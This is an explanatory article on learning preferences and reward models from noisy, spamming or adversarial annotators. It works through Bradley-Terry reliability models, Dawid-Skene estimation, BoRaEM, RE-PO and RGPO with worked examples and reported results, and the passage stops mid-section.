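# Learning preferences from sources that may be reliable, noisy or adversarial

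## Preference sources and how they go wrong

Preference learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system infers what people want from the choices they make. The basic data are comparisons, in which a person looks at two options, such as two chatbot replies or two recordings of a robot arm, and says which is better. The system uses many of these comparisons to compute a score for every option, including options that nobody has compared. Engineers train chatbots and robots this way, and researchers use the same method to rank items that have no objective measure of quality.

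A source is any person or system that answers preference questions, including paid annotators, specialists, ordinary users and, increasingly, other AI models acting as judges. The learner tries to infer the target preference, which is the ranking or reward that sound answers would indicate. Careful sources, bored sources and sources that deliberately pick the worse option all give answers in the same form, so they are hard to tell apart without buying far more answers than the project can afford.

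### From comparisons to behaviour

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrate the process with an example from PRISM, a public dataset of people's ratings of language models. When someone asked who the president of South Africa was, one model answered Jacob Zuma. Another answered Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The annotator preferred the second answer, and that choice is one data point. Developers like comparisons because judging two answers is much easier than writing an ideal one.

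The next step is a reward model, a learned function that gives each option a score r. For chatbots, engineers usually take a language model and replace its output layer with one that produces a single number. Training adjusts the network until preferred options tend to score higher than rejected ones. A project that only needs to rank options can stop there. A chatbot or robot also needs a policy, the part of the system that chooses what to do, and reinforcement learning shifts this policy towards behaviour that the reward model scores highly. A penalty keeps the policy close to its starting point, since otherwise it may drift into behaviour that the reward model scores too highly.

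Bad answers do more damage when a system alternates between learning from answers and asking new questions. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) studies this setting with simulated robots. An error in the learned reward changes how the robot moves, and the next round of comparisons uses those movements.

Most reward models rest on an equation that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

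P(i preferred to j) = σ(r_i − r_j), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns any gap between two scores into a probability. A gap of zero gives 50%, and a large gap in favour of i gives nearly 100%. The learner fits the model by choosing the scores that make the observed answers most probable, which means maximising the sum of log σ(r_winner − r_loser) over all comparisons. Because the predictions depend only on gaps, adding ten points to every option's score changes none of them, so comparisons cannot determine which score counts as zero.

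### Adding reliability

This equation has no place for differences between the people answering. Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023), in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, observe that almost all deployed systems assume a single standard teacher, although the feedback comes from a large and mixed crowd. The usual repair multiplies the gap by a number β, the reliability of the source:

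P(i preferred to j) = σ(β(r_i − r_j))

Freedman and colleagues let β be zero or positive. Hosseini and colleagues also allow negative values, for sources that reverse the target preference. For four sources and three gaps, the table gives the share of answers that match the target preference.

| Reliability β | Gap of 0.25 | Gap of 1 | Gap of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 62% | 88% | 99.8% |
| 0.5 | 53% | 62% | 82% |
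| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| −2 | 38% | 12% | 0.2% |

A reliable source has a positive β, so its answers follow the target preference more often than not. A noisy source makes random errors. Nearly every human source is noisy to some degree, and a source with β = 0 answers at random. An adversarial source chooses its answers to mislead, and the simplest kind has a constant negative β.

The source at β = −2 is wrong 88% of the time on a gap of 1, but it is as informative as the source at β = 2 because a learner that knew the sign of β could reverse every answer. The source at β = 0 is right more often, 50% of the time, but its answers are random and give no information about the preference.

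β has no absolute scale, since doubling every β and halving every gap leaves all the probabilities where they were. Reversing the sign of every β and every score also leaves them unchanged. That ambiguity is more dangerous, because a learner that settles on the wrong sign will pursue exactly what people dislike.

### How answers go wrong

The equation describes random error. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about a user, includes a direct test of it. Ten participants returned after three days and judged the same pairs of replies again, with their first choices hidden. They favored the same reply in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. The figure was 74% when they had first called one reply much better, and 59%, not far from chance, when they had called it slightly better. The test is small, but the result is in the direction that Bradley–Terry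 predicts, with more errors when the gap between replies is narrower.

Inattention produces a different error curve, with mistakes even on easy questions. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models an annotator who answers some questions carefully and flips a coin on the rest. Suppose a source with β = 2 flips a coin on half of its questions. On a gap of 3, it would be right 99.8% of the time with full attention, but the coin flips lower that to 75%. A wrong answer to an easy question is therefore better evidence of carelessness than a wrong answer to a hard one.

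Averaging over many sources corrects both of these faults if the sources err independently. If eleven independent sources are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right 92% of the time. Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels*, note that majority voting assumes both independence and equal reliability. Shared bias breaks the independence assumption. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists two common examples: longer answers look more helpful, and people prefer fluent answers that are wrong. Suppose the shorter of two answers is better by 1 point, but every source has a bias of 1.5 points toward the longer one. A source with β = 2 is then right with probability σ(2 × (1 − 1.5)), about 27%, and a majority of eleven such sources is right about 5% of the time, which is worse than any single source. Using a separate β for each source does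 not help, because the sources agree with one another and all of them look reliable.

Shared bias is a practical concern with AI judges. In *TaP* (2025), a study of automatically generated preference data, AI annotators agreed with one another more than 90% of the time, while human annotators agreed nearly 80% of the time. The AI annotators' higher agreement could come from accuracy or from a shared bias. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, automatic evaluators were biased towards personalised replies, choosing them much more often than the users themselves did, and an AI judge predicted the users' choices only about 60% of the time.

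Spam comes from annotators who want to be paid without doing the work. Clicking at random gives β = 0, and so does always choosing the left-hand option when the order is random. Spammers who paste the question into a chatbot are harder to handle. Their answers may well be better than chance, but fifty annotators who use the same chatbot amount to one source with one set of biases, and the learner treats them as fifty independent sources.

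Steady reversal can come from an honest mistake, such as misreading which end of the scale means "better", as well as from sabotage. Because it is consistent, it leaves a detectable pattern. Strategic lying is worse because the source can avoid leaving one. It might answer honestly wherever it expects a check and lie only on the few questions that matter to it, so no fixed β describes its answers. Liu, Wang and colleagues similarly distinguish annotators who answer randomly to save effort from those who misreport to sway the combined result.

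### Why it helps to know who answered

A reliable source with β = 2 gets a comparison with a gap of 1 wrong about once in eight tries, so a single wrong answer is weak evidence that a source is unreliable. Five wrong answers in a row are much stronger evidence, because the reliable source would give them only about once in 42,000 attempts. A coin-flipper would do so once in 32 attempts, and a source with β = −2 more than half the time.

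Suppose one source in twenty is a reverser and the rest are reliable. After a source gives one wrong answer, the probability that it is reliable is still 72%. After five wrong answers out of five, the probability that it is a reverser is 99.9%. This calculation assumes that the learner can recognise a wrong answer. Usually it cannot, so it must estimate the right answers and the sources' reliabilities together.

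When answers aren't labeled by source, a mix of reliable and reversing sources can look like a uniformly noisy crowd. If 80% of sources have β = 2 and 20% have β = −2, about 73% of the pooled answers are correct on a gap of 1, the same as for a uniform crowd with β = 1. Easy questions make the mixture detectable, since the pool never rises above 80% correct while the uniform crowd reaches 95% on a gap of 3. Even then, the learner knows only that some sources are reversing their answers, not which ones.

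Hosseini and colleagues' method needs only an identity number for each source, but common practice discards even that. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, point out that existing training methods treat a 3-to-2 vote the same as a 5-to-0 vote. The reward model never receives the record of who cast the three votes, even though that record might have reversed the verdict.

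### How much real sources differ

Disagreement is common in the preference datasets used to train language models. Freedman and colleagues cite three projects from 2020 and 2022 in which annotators and researchers disagreed 23% to 37% of the time. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) obtained the individual votes for two datasets previously published only in aggregated form. In MultiPref, four annotators judged each of 10,000 pairs, and their opinions diverged on 39% of them. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators judged each of 12,000 pairs, and their opinions diverged on 24%.

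These rates overstate unreliability. Zhang and colleagues read samples of the disputed pairs and traced most disputes to matters on which sensible people differ, such as length, format or how to interpret a vague request. The same caution applies to *RE-PO* (2025), which estimated the reliability of each of 227 MultiPref annotators and found that most scored well but a noticeable minority scored poorly. The scores depend largely on agreement with other annotators, so someone with unusual taste could score as poorly as someone who never read the replies.

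Taste is a less plausible explanation when people contradict themselves. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) compared the scores that individual annotators gave to very similar items. The median annotator in PRISM gave scores at least 15 points apart, on a 100-point scale, for 56% of such pairs. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, the figure was 37%. One person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions, presumably because there is nothing in a greeting to have a preference about.

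The less consistent annotators in PluriHarms also rated content as less harmful, and removing them reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Averaging ratings does not remove errors that lean in one direction. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether the new verdicts would train a better reward model, and the remaining annotators could be consistent but wrong.

Spam is harder to measure, because successful spam looks like honest work. Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* summarises an *Inc.* magazine investigation into Scale AI, which supplies annotators to AI developers. According to internal documents, contributors to a programme for Google flooded it with gibberish, false information and text from ChatGPT between March 2023 and April 2024. Former contractors said many spammers got paid anyway, and some who lost their accounts came back through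 a VPN. Scale AI disputed the story and said its safeguards removed spam before anything reached customers.

*People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reports a newer case, in which contractors said colleagues had lost their jobs for handing the work to a chatbot. Another contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, admitted to either choosing at random or deliberately picking the worst output, which means their β moved between 0 and a negative value. The instructions for OpenAI's reviewers include "Judge the overall pattern, not one clue" and forbid AI-detection software as unreliable.

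These accounts come from a few anonymous workers, but researchers report similar trouble. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026, *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*) surveyed 100 researchers who had collected written answers from online workers, and 44 of them had noticed AI-generated text. The share was 60% among those with more than five years' experience, which suggests that less experienced researchers miss some of it. The most common clues were an AI-like writing style and suspiciously fast completion. A comparison is often a single click and has no writing style, so a learner has little evidence of AI use except timing and the pattern of answers.

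A learner that draws on such a pool has to judge its sources with few questions, because good answers are hard to get, and every question it uses to check a source is one fewer for learning the target preference. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* collected 1,047 judgments, of which 75 were repeats that served only to test consistency. Quality checks removed another 151, and setting aside ties and slight preferences left 291 comparisons for the reward model.

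## Estimating reliability from the answers themselves

A learner usually knows neither the right answers nor how reliable each source is, but knowing either would let it work out the other. The standard solution is to guess one, use that guess to estimate the other, and alternate until both estimates stop changing.

How often sources agree with each other is evidence of how reliable each one is. Suppose Ana answers 90% of comparisons correctly, Ben 80% and Cara 60%, and their errors are independent. Ana and Ben then agree 74% of the time, because both are right 72% of the time and both are wrong 2% of the time. Ana and Cara agree 58% of the time, and Ben and Cara 56%.

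A learner that sees only these three agreement rates can recover all three accuracies. Define a source's edge as twice its accuracy minus one, so that a coin-flipper has an edge of 0 and the three sources have edges of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2. Two sources agree at a rate of (1 + the product of their edges) / 2, so the learner can compute the three products: 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12. Ana's edge squared is 0.48 × 0.16 / 0.12 = 0.64, which makes her edge 0.8. (It could also be −0.8, since three people with accuracies of 10%, 20% and 40% would agree at exactly the same rates, and the learner needs some outside assumption to rule that out.)

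Two sources are not enough, because they give only one product from which to solve for two unknowns. Ibrahim and colleagues report that three annotators are also enough in a more general setting with any number of possible labels, as long as they have labelled enough of the same items and their answers distinguish all the labels.

### Dawid and Skene's method

Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the classic estimation method in 1979. They described each source by a confusion matrix, a table that gives the probability of each answer for each possible truth. For a comparison with two options, the table contains two free numbers: how often the source picks left when left is better, and how often it picks right when right is better. A careful source might have 0.9 for both, while a spammer who always clicks left has 1 and 0. A common simplification uses a single accuracy p for both cases.

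The algorithm is an example of expectation–maximisation (EM), a general technique for fitting models with hidden quantities, here the right answer to each question. In the expectation step, or E-step, the learner uses the current accuracies to compute the probability that each option is the better one. In the maximisation step, or M-step, it uses those probabilities to update each source's accuracy, which becomes the average probability that the source's answers were right.

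Suppose three sources answer the same ten comparisons. The first two agree on all ten, and the third disagrees with them on four. The learner starts by assuming that each source is right 70% of the time. On the six unanimous comparisons, the shared answer is right with probability 0.7³ / (0.7³ + 0.3³), or 93%. On the four split comparisons, the majority is right with probability 70%. Averaging each source's probability of being right over the ten comparisons gives a new accuracy estimate of 84% for the first two sources and 68% for the third. After another round the estimates are 96% and 62%, and they eventually settle at 100% and 60%.

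The final estimate is far too confident for ten questions, and it depends entirely on the assumption that the sources err independently. If the first two had pasted every question into the same chatbot, the learner would still have estimated that both were perfect. Ibrahim and colleagues describe a partial fix that groups annotators whose answers are unusually similar, estimates one collective answer for each group, and then combines the groups. In a simulation with 80 annotators in four groups, this beat methods that ignored the grouping. It can't help when everyone shares the same bias, because there is no second group to compare with.

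### How much each answer counts

Suppose that a source is right with probability p, and that before anyone answers, either option is equally likely to be better. By Bayes' rule, the source's answer multiplies the odds in favour of its choice by p / (1 − p). Further independent answers multiply the odds again, and taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. An answer therefore counts as a vote with weight

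ln(p / (1 − p))

A source that is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.20, and one that is right 60% of the time has a weight of 0.405. One 90% source outweighs five 60% sources who all disagree with it, because their combined weight is only 2.03, but it is right in just 54% of such cases. If a sixth 60% source also disagreed, the six together would outweigh the 90% source.

A source that guesses at random has a weight of zero. If the learner knows that a source is right only 10% of the time, the source's weight is −2.20, so its vote for one option counts toward the other as strongly as a vote for that other option from a source that is right 90% of the time.

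The same arithmetic can overturn a 3-to-2 vote. If the three voters in the majority are each right 65% of the time and the two dissenters are each right 80% of the time, the majority's weights total 1.86 and the dissenters' total 2.77, which gives the dissenters a 71% chance of being right.

All of this assumes that the accuracies are known, but estimates of them can be badly wrong when a source has answered few questions. A source that seems to have answered four out of four correctly has an estimated accuracy of 100%, and so gets infinite weight. Bayesian versions avoid this by starting from a prior distribution, which keeps each estimate away from the extremes until there is enough evidence to move it there.

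On real data, Dawid and Skene's method usually beats majority voting. Ibrahim and colleagues compared the two on three sets of labels from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Dawid and Skene's method had a lower error rate than majority voting on all three: 30.0% versus 34.9% on TREC, a document-retrieval dataset; 12.0% versus 21.3% on Bluebird, an image dataset; and 7.3% versus 10.3% on RTE, where annotators judged whether one text follows from another. It took about three seconds on TREC, which has 762 annotators and 19,033 items.

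Modelling reliability does not always improve accuracy. In the same comparison, a method that computes reliabilities from the dominant pattern in the table of answers got 49% of the RTE labels wrong, barely better than guessing. Its derivation assumes that every annotator labels every item, which almost never happens in a paid crowd. EM can handle missing answers, but it finds only a local optimum, so a bad starting guess can still produce a bad result.

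### Adding a ranking

Dawid and Skene's method treats every question separately, so a question that only one source answered provides very little information about that source's reliability. This is a serious limitation for ranking. For example, a set of 9,150 photographs has almost 42 million possible pairs, most of which will never get an answer.

Scores get around the problem. If photograph A usually beats B, and B usually beats C, then a source who prefers C to A has probably made a mistake, even if nobody else has compared those two. Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, built this idea into a model that later researchers call Crowd-BT. It assumes that each source arrives at an answer as in the Bradley–Terry model, reports that answer with probability q, and reverses it otherwise:

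P(i preferred to j) = q σ(r_i − r_j) + (1 − q) σ(r_j − r_i)

At q = 1 the model is ordinary Bradley–Terry. At q = ½ the answers are random, and at q = 0 the source always reverses the preference. The learner alternates between estimating the scores and estimating the q values. Chen and colleagues set the starting values using test questions with known answers.

The alternative is to multiply the score gap by β. The two models give almost the same results for hard questions but diverge for easy ones. The table compares two sources that are equally accurate on a gap of 1.

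| Score gap | Reversing, q = 0.8 | Scaling, β = 0.57 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 54% correct | 54% correct |
| 1 | 64% | 64% |
| 3 | 77% | 85% |
| 6 | 80% | 97% |

Under Crowd-BT, the source gets at least one question in five wrong, however easy the questions are. This is mathematically identical to a source that answers properly 60% of the time and flips a coin the rest of the time, which is how Liu, Wang and colleagues model inattention. Crowd-BT therefore suits people whose attention lapses. Under scaling, errors almost disappear once the difference between the options is large enough, so it suits people who struggle with close calls.

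The choice also affects how the learner reacts to a single misclick. With a gap of 6, a wrong answer has a 20% probability in the first model and 3% in the second, so the same misclick counts more heavily against a source's β than against its q.

Neither model accounts for answers that depend on something irrelevant, such as which option appeared on the left. Factor-BT, a 2019 extension, does so by assuming that the source judges the items properly with some probability and otherwise answers based on known features of the display. This only works if the project has recorded those features.

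### BoRaEM step by step

*Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the scaled version. Finding the scores would be routine if the reliabilities were fixed, and vice versa. But β and r multiply each other, so the joint problem can have several peaks. An earlier method, HBTL, fits the same model with many small gradient steps. The paper's new algorithm, BoRaEM, replaces these steps with exact formulas.

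Suppose a source preferred item w to item l in one comparison. Let d = r_w − r_l be the current score gap, which is positive if the source chose the higher-scoring item and negative if it chose the lower-scoring one. Let η = βd be the log-odds the current model gives the source's answer.

In the E-step, the algorithm computes a number κ for each comparison:

κ = tanh(η/2) / (2η), or ¼ when η = 0

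This comes from Pólya–Gamma augmentation, which introduces a hidden variable for each comparison. If the hidden variables were known, the logistic term would become quadratic in η. κ is the hidden variable's expected value, and each comparison contributes η/2 − κη²/2 to the quantity the algorithm maximises. κ is largest, at 0.25, when η = 0 and the model gives both answers equal probability. It falls to 0.19 at η = ±2 and to 0.08 at η = ±6.

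The M-step starts with the reliabilities. Because the function is now a parabola in β, its peak has a simple formula:

β = Σd / (2 Σκd²)

where the sums run over all of a source's comparisons. Suppose that a source has answered four questions, each with a gap of 1, and chose the higher-scoring item in three of them. Then Σd = 3 − 1 = 2. With every κ at its starting value of 0.25, Σκd² = 1, so β = 1. Recomputing κ and β a few more times gives β = 1.10, which is ln(0.75/0.25), the log-odds weight of a source that is right 75% of the time. So on a gap of 1, β is simply the weight from the voting rule. If the source had chosen the higher-scoring item only once in four, β would have been −1.10.

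BoRaEM adds 1 to Σκd² by default, which is equivalent to a prior belief that β is near zero. With four answers, this reduces the estimate from 1.10 to about 0.5. With 400 answers and the same success rate, the estimate is about 1.08, so the prior hardly matters.

The scores come next. For each item, the M-step gives the equation

r_j = [ Σ_wins (β/2 + β²κ r_opponent) + Σ_losses (−β/2 + β²κ r_opponent) ] / Σ β²κ

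An item's score is a weighted average of its opponents' scores, plus some credit for each win and minus some for each loss. A win reported by a source with β = 1 adds ½ to the sum. If the source has β = 0, the win adds nothing and its β² term is also zero, so the comparison has no effect. If the source has β = −1, the win subtracts ½, as a loss reported by a source with β = 1 would, so the algorithm inverts adversarial answers without a separate rule.

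Every item's equation contains other items' scores, so the algorithm solves all the equations together as a linear system. The solution is unique, apart from the arbitrary zero point, if the comparisons with non-zero weight connect all the items. BoRaEM alternates between the two updates several times, recomputes κ, and repeats until the fit stops improving. After each round it shifts the scores so that they average zero and rescales them, adjusting every β to compensate. All sources start at β = 0.8, so the algorithm initially treats them as equally reliable.

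### What the convergence theorem covers

Shejole and colleagues prove that the fit never gets worse from one round to the next and that the algorithm converges to a stationary point, where small changes no longer improve the fit. The M-step amounts to reconstructing a table from a sample of differences between its entries. The table has a row for each source and a column for each item, and each entry is the source's β multiplied by the item's score. Shejole and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, every local optimum of this problem is near the best solution, within an error bound that depends on how closely such a table can fit the data.

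Neither result shows that the final scores are correct, or even that they are the most probable ones. The algorithm can still end at a local maximum of the original problem that isn't the highest, even if each M-step finds the best solution to that round's simplified problem.

The conditions are also very restrictive. The proof limits scores to between −0.1 and 0.1 and reliabilities to between −1 and 1, which caps the log-odds at 0.2, so even the best source could be right only 55% of the time. The proof also assumes that sources and items are paired at random, and it requires a number of comparisons proportional to the number of sources times the number of items. For the larger of the two real datasets tested, that product is 37 million, about 150 times the number of comparisons available.

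The theorem also requires that no source's comparisons form a loop, such as A with B, B with C and C with A. Not counting repeated questions, a source that avoids loops must answer fewer questions than there are items, so the total is less than the number of sources times the number of items. The constants in the proof require many times that product. It is hard to see how a realistic dataset could satisfy both conditions. The theorem gives some insight into why the alternating updates behave well, but the case for using BoRaEM depends on the experiments.

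### Results on real and simulated crowds

The FaceAge dataset contains 250,249 comparisons in which 4,091 workers picked the older person from two photographs. The true ages are known, so researchers can check the resulting ranking. The Passage dataset contains 11,763 comparisons by 624 workers, who judged which of two texts was harder to read. Shejole and colleagues measured accuracy as the share of item pairs that each method put in the right order.

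| Method | FaceAge accuracy | Passage accuracy | Time on FaceAge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley–Terry | 79.01% | 68.04% | 0.9 s |
| Factor-BT | 79.16% | 69.47% | 169 s |
| Crowd-BT | 79.17% | 70.02% | 138 s |
| HBTL | 79.20% | 69.53% | 83 s |
| BoRaEM | 79.21% | 69.59% | 6.6 s |

On FaceAge, estimating reliability improves accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, probably mainly because the dataset's creators had already removed workers who failed on pairs with a large age difference. If the remaining workers have about the same β, the model is nearly identical to plain Bradley–Terry. The average photograph also appears in 55 comparisons, enough for many individual errors to cancel out. Much of the remaining error is probably shared across workers, since some people look older than they are, and reweighting the workers can't correct that.

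The gains on Passage are larger, between 1.4 and 2 percentage points for the four methods that estimate reliability. The original study didn't mention removing spammers, so more bad answers may have remained in the data. Crowd-BT does best here, possibly because judging reading difficulty is tedious and causes lapses of attention. But the differences between the reliability methods are small, and a single dataset of this size is too little evidence to be sure.

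BoRaEM leads HBTL by only 0.01 points on FaceAge, as one would expect from two ways of fitting the same model. Its main advantage is that it runs about 13 times faster than HBTL and 21 times faster than Crowd-BT.

The results changed when Shejole and colleagues added artificial spammers to FaceAge. These included random clickers, sources that favour one side of the screen, sources that reverse their answers, and an equal mixture of all three. Spammers made up as much as 44% of the crowd. BoRaEM and HBTL held up best, followed by Crowd-BT and Factor-BT, while the accuracy of plain Bradley–Terry fell substantially.

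For example, suppose that workers judge some pair correctly 80% of the time, and that 44% of them then start reversing their answers. Only about 54% of the pooled answers will be right. Plain Bradley–Terry would estimate that the two items are nearly tied, whereas a method that identifies the reversers can recover nearly all of the original signal.

These tests are easier than a real attack because the artificial spammers behave consistently and in ways that a fixed β describes well. Genuine workers were also always the majority.

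### Why a few answers per source are not enough

Estimating reliability adds one unknown for every source, and a source that answers only a few questions provides little evidence of its reliability. A source with 60% accuracy has a 13% chance of getting four questions out of four right, while a source with 90% accuracy has a 34% chance of getting at least one of the four wrong. A learner that trusted such short records would sometimes rank the worse source above the better one. The learner also has to infer the right answers from the same sparse data, and errors in those answers distort its reliability estimates.

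Shejole and colleagues simulated 500 workers who made between 2,000 and 100,000 comparisons in total, or between 4 and 200 each on average. When no worker was adversarial, plain Bradley–Terry did better than the methods that estimate reliability if data were sparse, but those methods did better with more data. When β ranged evenly from −1 to 1, so that half the workers were adversarial, the methods that ignored reliability did badly however much data they had.

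Whether to estimate reliability depends on the likely amount of spam as well as the number of answers. Estimating it adds noise when the crowd is small and honest, but when the crowd has many reversers, even a rough estimate is much better than counting everyone equally. Between these extremes, a strong prior limits the noise by keeping the estimates for sources with few answers close together. However, BoRaEM's default prior pulls these estimates towards zero, so newcomers get little weight until they have answered more questions.

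### Estimating reliability while training a language model

Rankings of photographs involve a fixed set of items that appear in many comparisons. Chatbot replies usually appear in only one, so the learner can't estimate a separate score for each. It needs a neural network that predicts from the text which reply is better.

Many developers train the chatbot directly on recorded preferences, without a separate reward model, using direct preference optimisation (DPO). A reply's score is the logarithm of the ratio of its current probability to its probability when training began, multiplied by a constant. Training widens the gap between the scores of preferred and rejected replies. Standard DPO treats every recorded preference as correct.

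*RE-PO* adds the same reversal probability as Crowd-BT. Suppose that the language model currently gives the recorded preference a probability of p, and that the source is right with probability q. The E-step computes the confidence w that the recorded preference is correct:

w = pq / (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q))

The M-step then trains the language model towards the recorded preference with weight w and towards the opposite preference with weight 1 − w. It also sets each source's q to the average confidence in its answers. Recomputing this average over the whole dataset after each training step would be slow, so the practical version moves q a tenth of the way towards the average for the current batch.

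With q at its starting value of 0.9 and a language model that gives the label even odds (p = 0.5), w is 0.9, so training mostly follows the label. If the language model gives the label a probability of only 5%, w falls to 0.32 and training pushes in the opposite direction, so a sufficiently confident language model can override the source.

Low confidence in a label is sometimes justified. In one training example, the prompt asks for a single number from 1 to 14 and nothing else. The reply marked as better gives the right number, then adds a long series of invented problems and solutions, some of them wrong. The rejected reply gives the same number with a short explanation. The trained system's confidence in that label was 0.037.

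But the language model is also learning from the labels that it helps to judge. RE-PO includes a proof that the estimated q converges to the source's true accuracy from any starting value strictly between 0 and 1. The proof assumes that the language model already predicts the true preferences perfectly, in which case there would be little left to learn. A model that starts with a strong bias could instead give high confidence to wrong labels that match the bias and underestimate the reliability of annotators who disagree. The results were more reassuring in a test with two simulated annotators, one of which had increasing amounts of artificial noise. The estimates stayed close to the true accuracies, with GPT-4o's labels treated as the truth.

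The main experiments trained two language models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, and measured how often an AI judge preferred their answers to a reference model's on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark. RE-PO raised DPO's win rate, corrected for answer length, from 28.5% to 35.5% for Mistral and from 40.8% to 44.1% for Llama. It also improved on three other training methods. Label smoothing, a much simpler technique that treats every label as slightly uncertain, did better than RE-PO in a few cases.

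The seven-point gain for Mistral depends heavily on the starting value of q. It was achieved with a starting q of 0.9. With starting values of 0.99, 0.75 and 0.55, the win rate was about 31%, a gain of two to three points. The training data also didn't record who gave each label, so RE-PO treated all the labels as coming from one source. These results therefore show the benefit of doubting individual answers, but not whether the learner can tell good sources from bad ones.

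MultiPref, with its 227 identified annotators, allows a better test. With a separate q for each annotator, RE-PO raised the length-corrected win rate from 28.8% to 31.8% for Mistral and from 36.7% to 41.1% for Llama, and the gains were similar with a different AI judge. But the comparison was with ordinary DPO, not with a version of RE-PO that pooled all the annotators, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from knowing who gave each answer.

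### Settling the votes before training

Huang and colleagues take a more traditional approach, Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO). They first run Dawid and Skene's algorithm on the votes, with three possible answers: the first reply is better, the second is better, or they tie. The language model plays no part in this step, so its biases can't affect the estimates, but the algorithm can't detect when a label makes no sense for the text.

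RGPO then discards the comparisons whose most probable answer is a tie and trains on the rest. It weights each comparison by how consistently the annotators voted, counting reliable annotators more. A unanimous vote gets the highest weight and an even split the lowest. Because RGPO measures reliability only relative to the other voters on the same question, a unanimous vote by poor annotators gets the same weight as one by excellent annotators.

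Huang and colleagues tested RGPO on MultiPref and HelpSteer2. With Llama-3-8B trained by DPO on MultiPref, RGPO raised the length-corrected win rate from 35.6% to 38.3% and the score on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user questions, from 43.7% to 46.6%. With Qwen2.5-7B, it raised the win rate by about one point and lowered the Arena-Hard score by about one point. The largest gains came with SimPO, a variant of DPO that is sensitive to noisy data. Training Llama with SimPO on HelpSteer2 lowered its uncorrected win rate from 31.6% to 12.3%. Adding RGPO raised it to 25.6%, which was still worse than the untrained model, although the model trained with RGPO did better than the untrained one after the correction for length.

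Most of the benefit seems to come from the Dawid–Skene step. The length-corrected win rate for Llama was 35.8% without that step, almost the same as for ordinary DPO, and 37.5% without the consistency weights.

That step also raised the share of ties in MultiPref from 12% to 29%, so RGPO trained on a smaller set with many disputed comparisons removed. Some of the improvement might come from dropping these hard cases rather than from reweighing votes. Huang and colleagues checked this by removing answers that the annotators had marked as uncertain, and found a smaller improvement, to 36.1%. But that filter removed only 4% of the answers, so a closer test would drop as many comparisons as RGPO does, choosing them by vote count alone.

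The two methods also score the same 227 people very differently. RE-PO puts most of them close to 1, while RGPO's scores average 0.65 and fall mostly between 0.5 and 0.8. This is partly because the methods define reliability differently. RGPO averages an annotator's accuracy across three possible answers, while RE-PO measures agreement with a language model that is training on the annotators' own labels. A reliability score is therefore useful for comparing sources within one method, but it isn't an absolute measure of how often someone is right.

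Even scores from the same method need to be compared with care. Huang and colleagues found that most MultiPref annotators with scores below 0.4 had labelled too few comparisons for a stable estimate. A project that dismissed its lowest-scoring annotators would therefore mainly dismiss its newest ones.

### The missing annotator numbers

Both methods have little data to learn from. Huang and colleagues found very few public datasets with several judgments of each comparison, and many open preference datasets don't record who gave which answer.

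HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its annotators, so Huang and colleagues treated the first judgment listed for every comparison as one person's, the second as another's, and so on. This gave them six artificial annotators, with reliability scores from 0.48 to 0.70. The six differed systematically in how they scored replies, which suggests that the positions contain some information. But each artificial annotator could still be a mixture of many people, and some of the differences might come from how the file was put together.

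A mixture of good and bad annotators gets an average reliability score, so the learner gives too much weight to the bad ones and too little to the good ones.

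## Trusting, ignoring or inverting a source

If each answer is labeled with its source, a learner can ignore a bad source or invert its answers. Ignoring the source is right when its answers are random, but it discards useful information when the source consistently reverses its answers.

Suppose four sources answer 250 questions each, three with β = 2 and one with β = −2. A learner that inverts the reverser keeps all 1,000 useful answers, while a learner that drops it keeps 750 and would need a third more answers from the other three sources to make up the difference.

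Inversion can help even when the learner is unsure of the sign of β. If it assigns a 60% chance to β = −2 and a 40% chance to β = 2, the inverted answer is right about 58% of the time on a gap of 1. That justifies a weight of 0.31, compared with 2 if the learner were certain that β = −2.

Jin, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Rank Aggregation via Heterogeneous Thurstone Preference Models*, measured how much accuracy inversion can preserve. They simulated nine sources ranking 20 items, three of them accurate and six close to guessing. With all nine honest, plain Bradley–Terry put 94% of pairs in the right order, and HBTL, which gives each source a signed reliability, put 98% in the right order. They then reversed three of the nine sources, including one of the accurate ones. Plain Bradley–Terry fell to 81%, while HBTL stayed at 98%.

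The gain on real answers was much smaller. When 199 paid workers compared the populations of 15 countries, the signed model got 94 of the 105 pairs right and plain Bradley–Terry got 92. Ordinary crowds may contain few people who consistently give reversed answers.

### One trust value for each source

A robot keeps producing new movements, so its learner needs a reward model that can score clips nobody has judged. Hosseini and colleagues propose TriTrust-PBRL (PBRL stands for preference-based reinforcement learning), which trains a neural network as the reward model and learns a trust value, α, for each source at the same time. This trust value is the learner's estimate of β. The predicted probability that source k prefers clip i to clip j is therefore σ(α_k (R_i − R_j)), where R is the sum of the rewards that the network gives to a clip's time steps.

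Training uses gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the numbers a little so that the recorded answers become more probable. A single answer moves the source's trust by an amount proportional to

(y − σ(α_k ΔR)) ΔR

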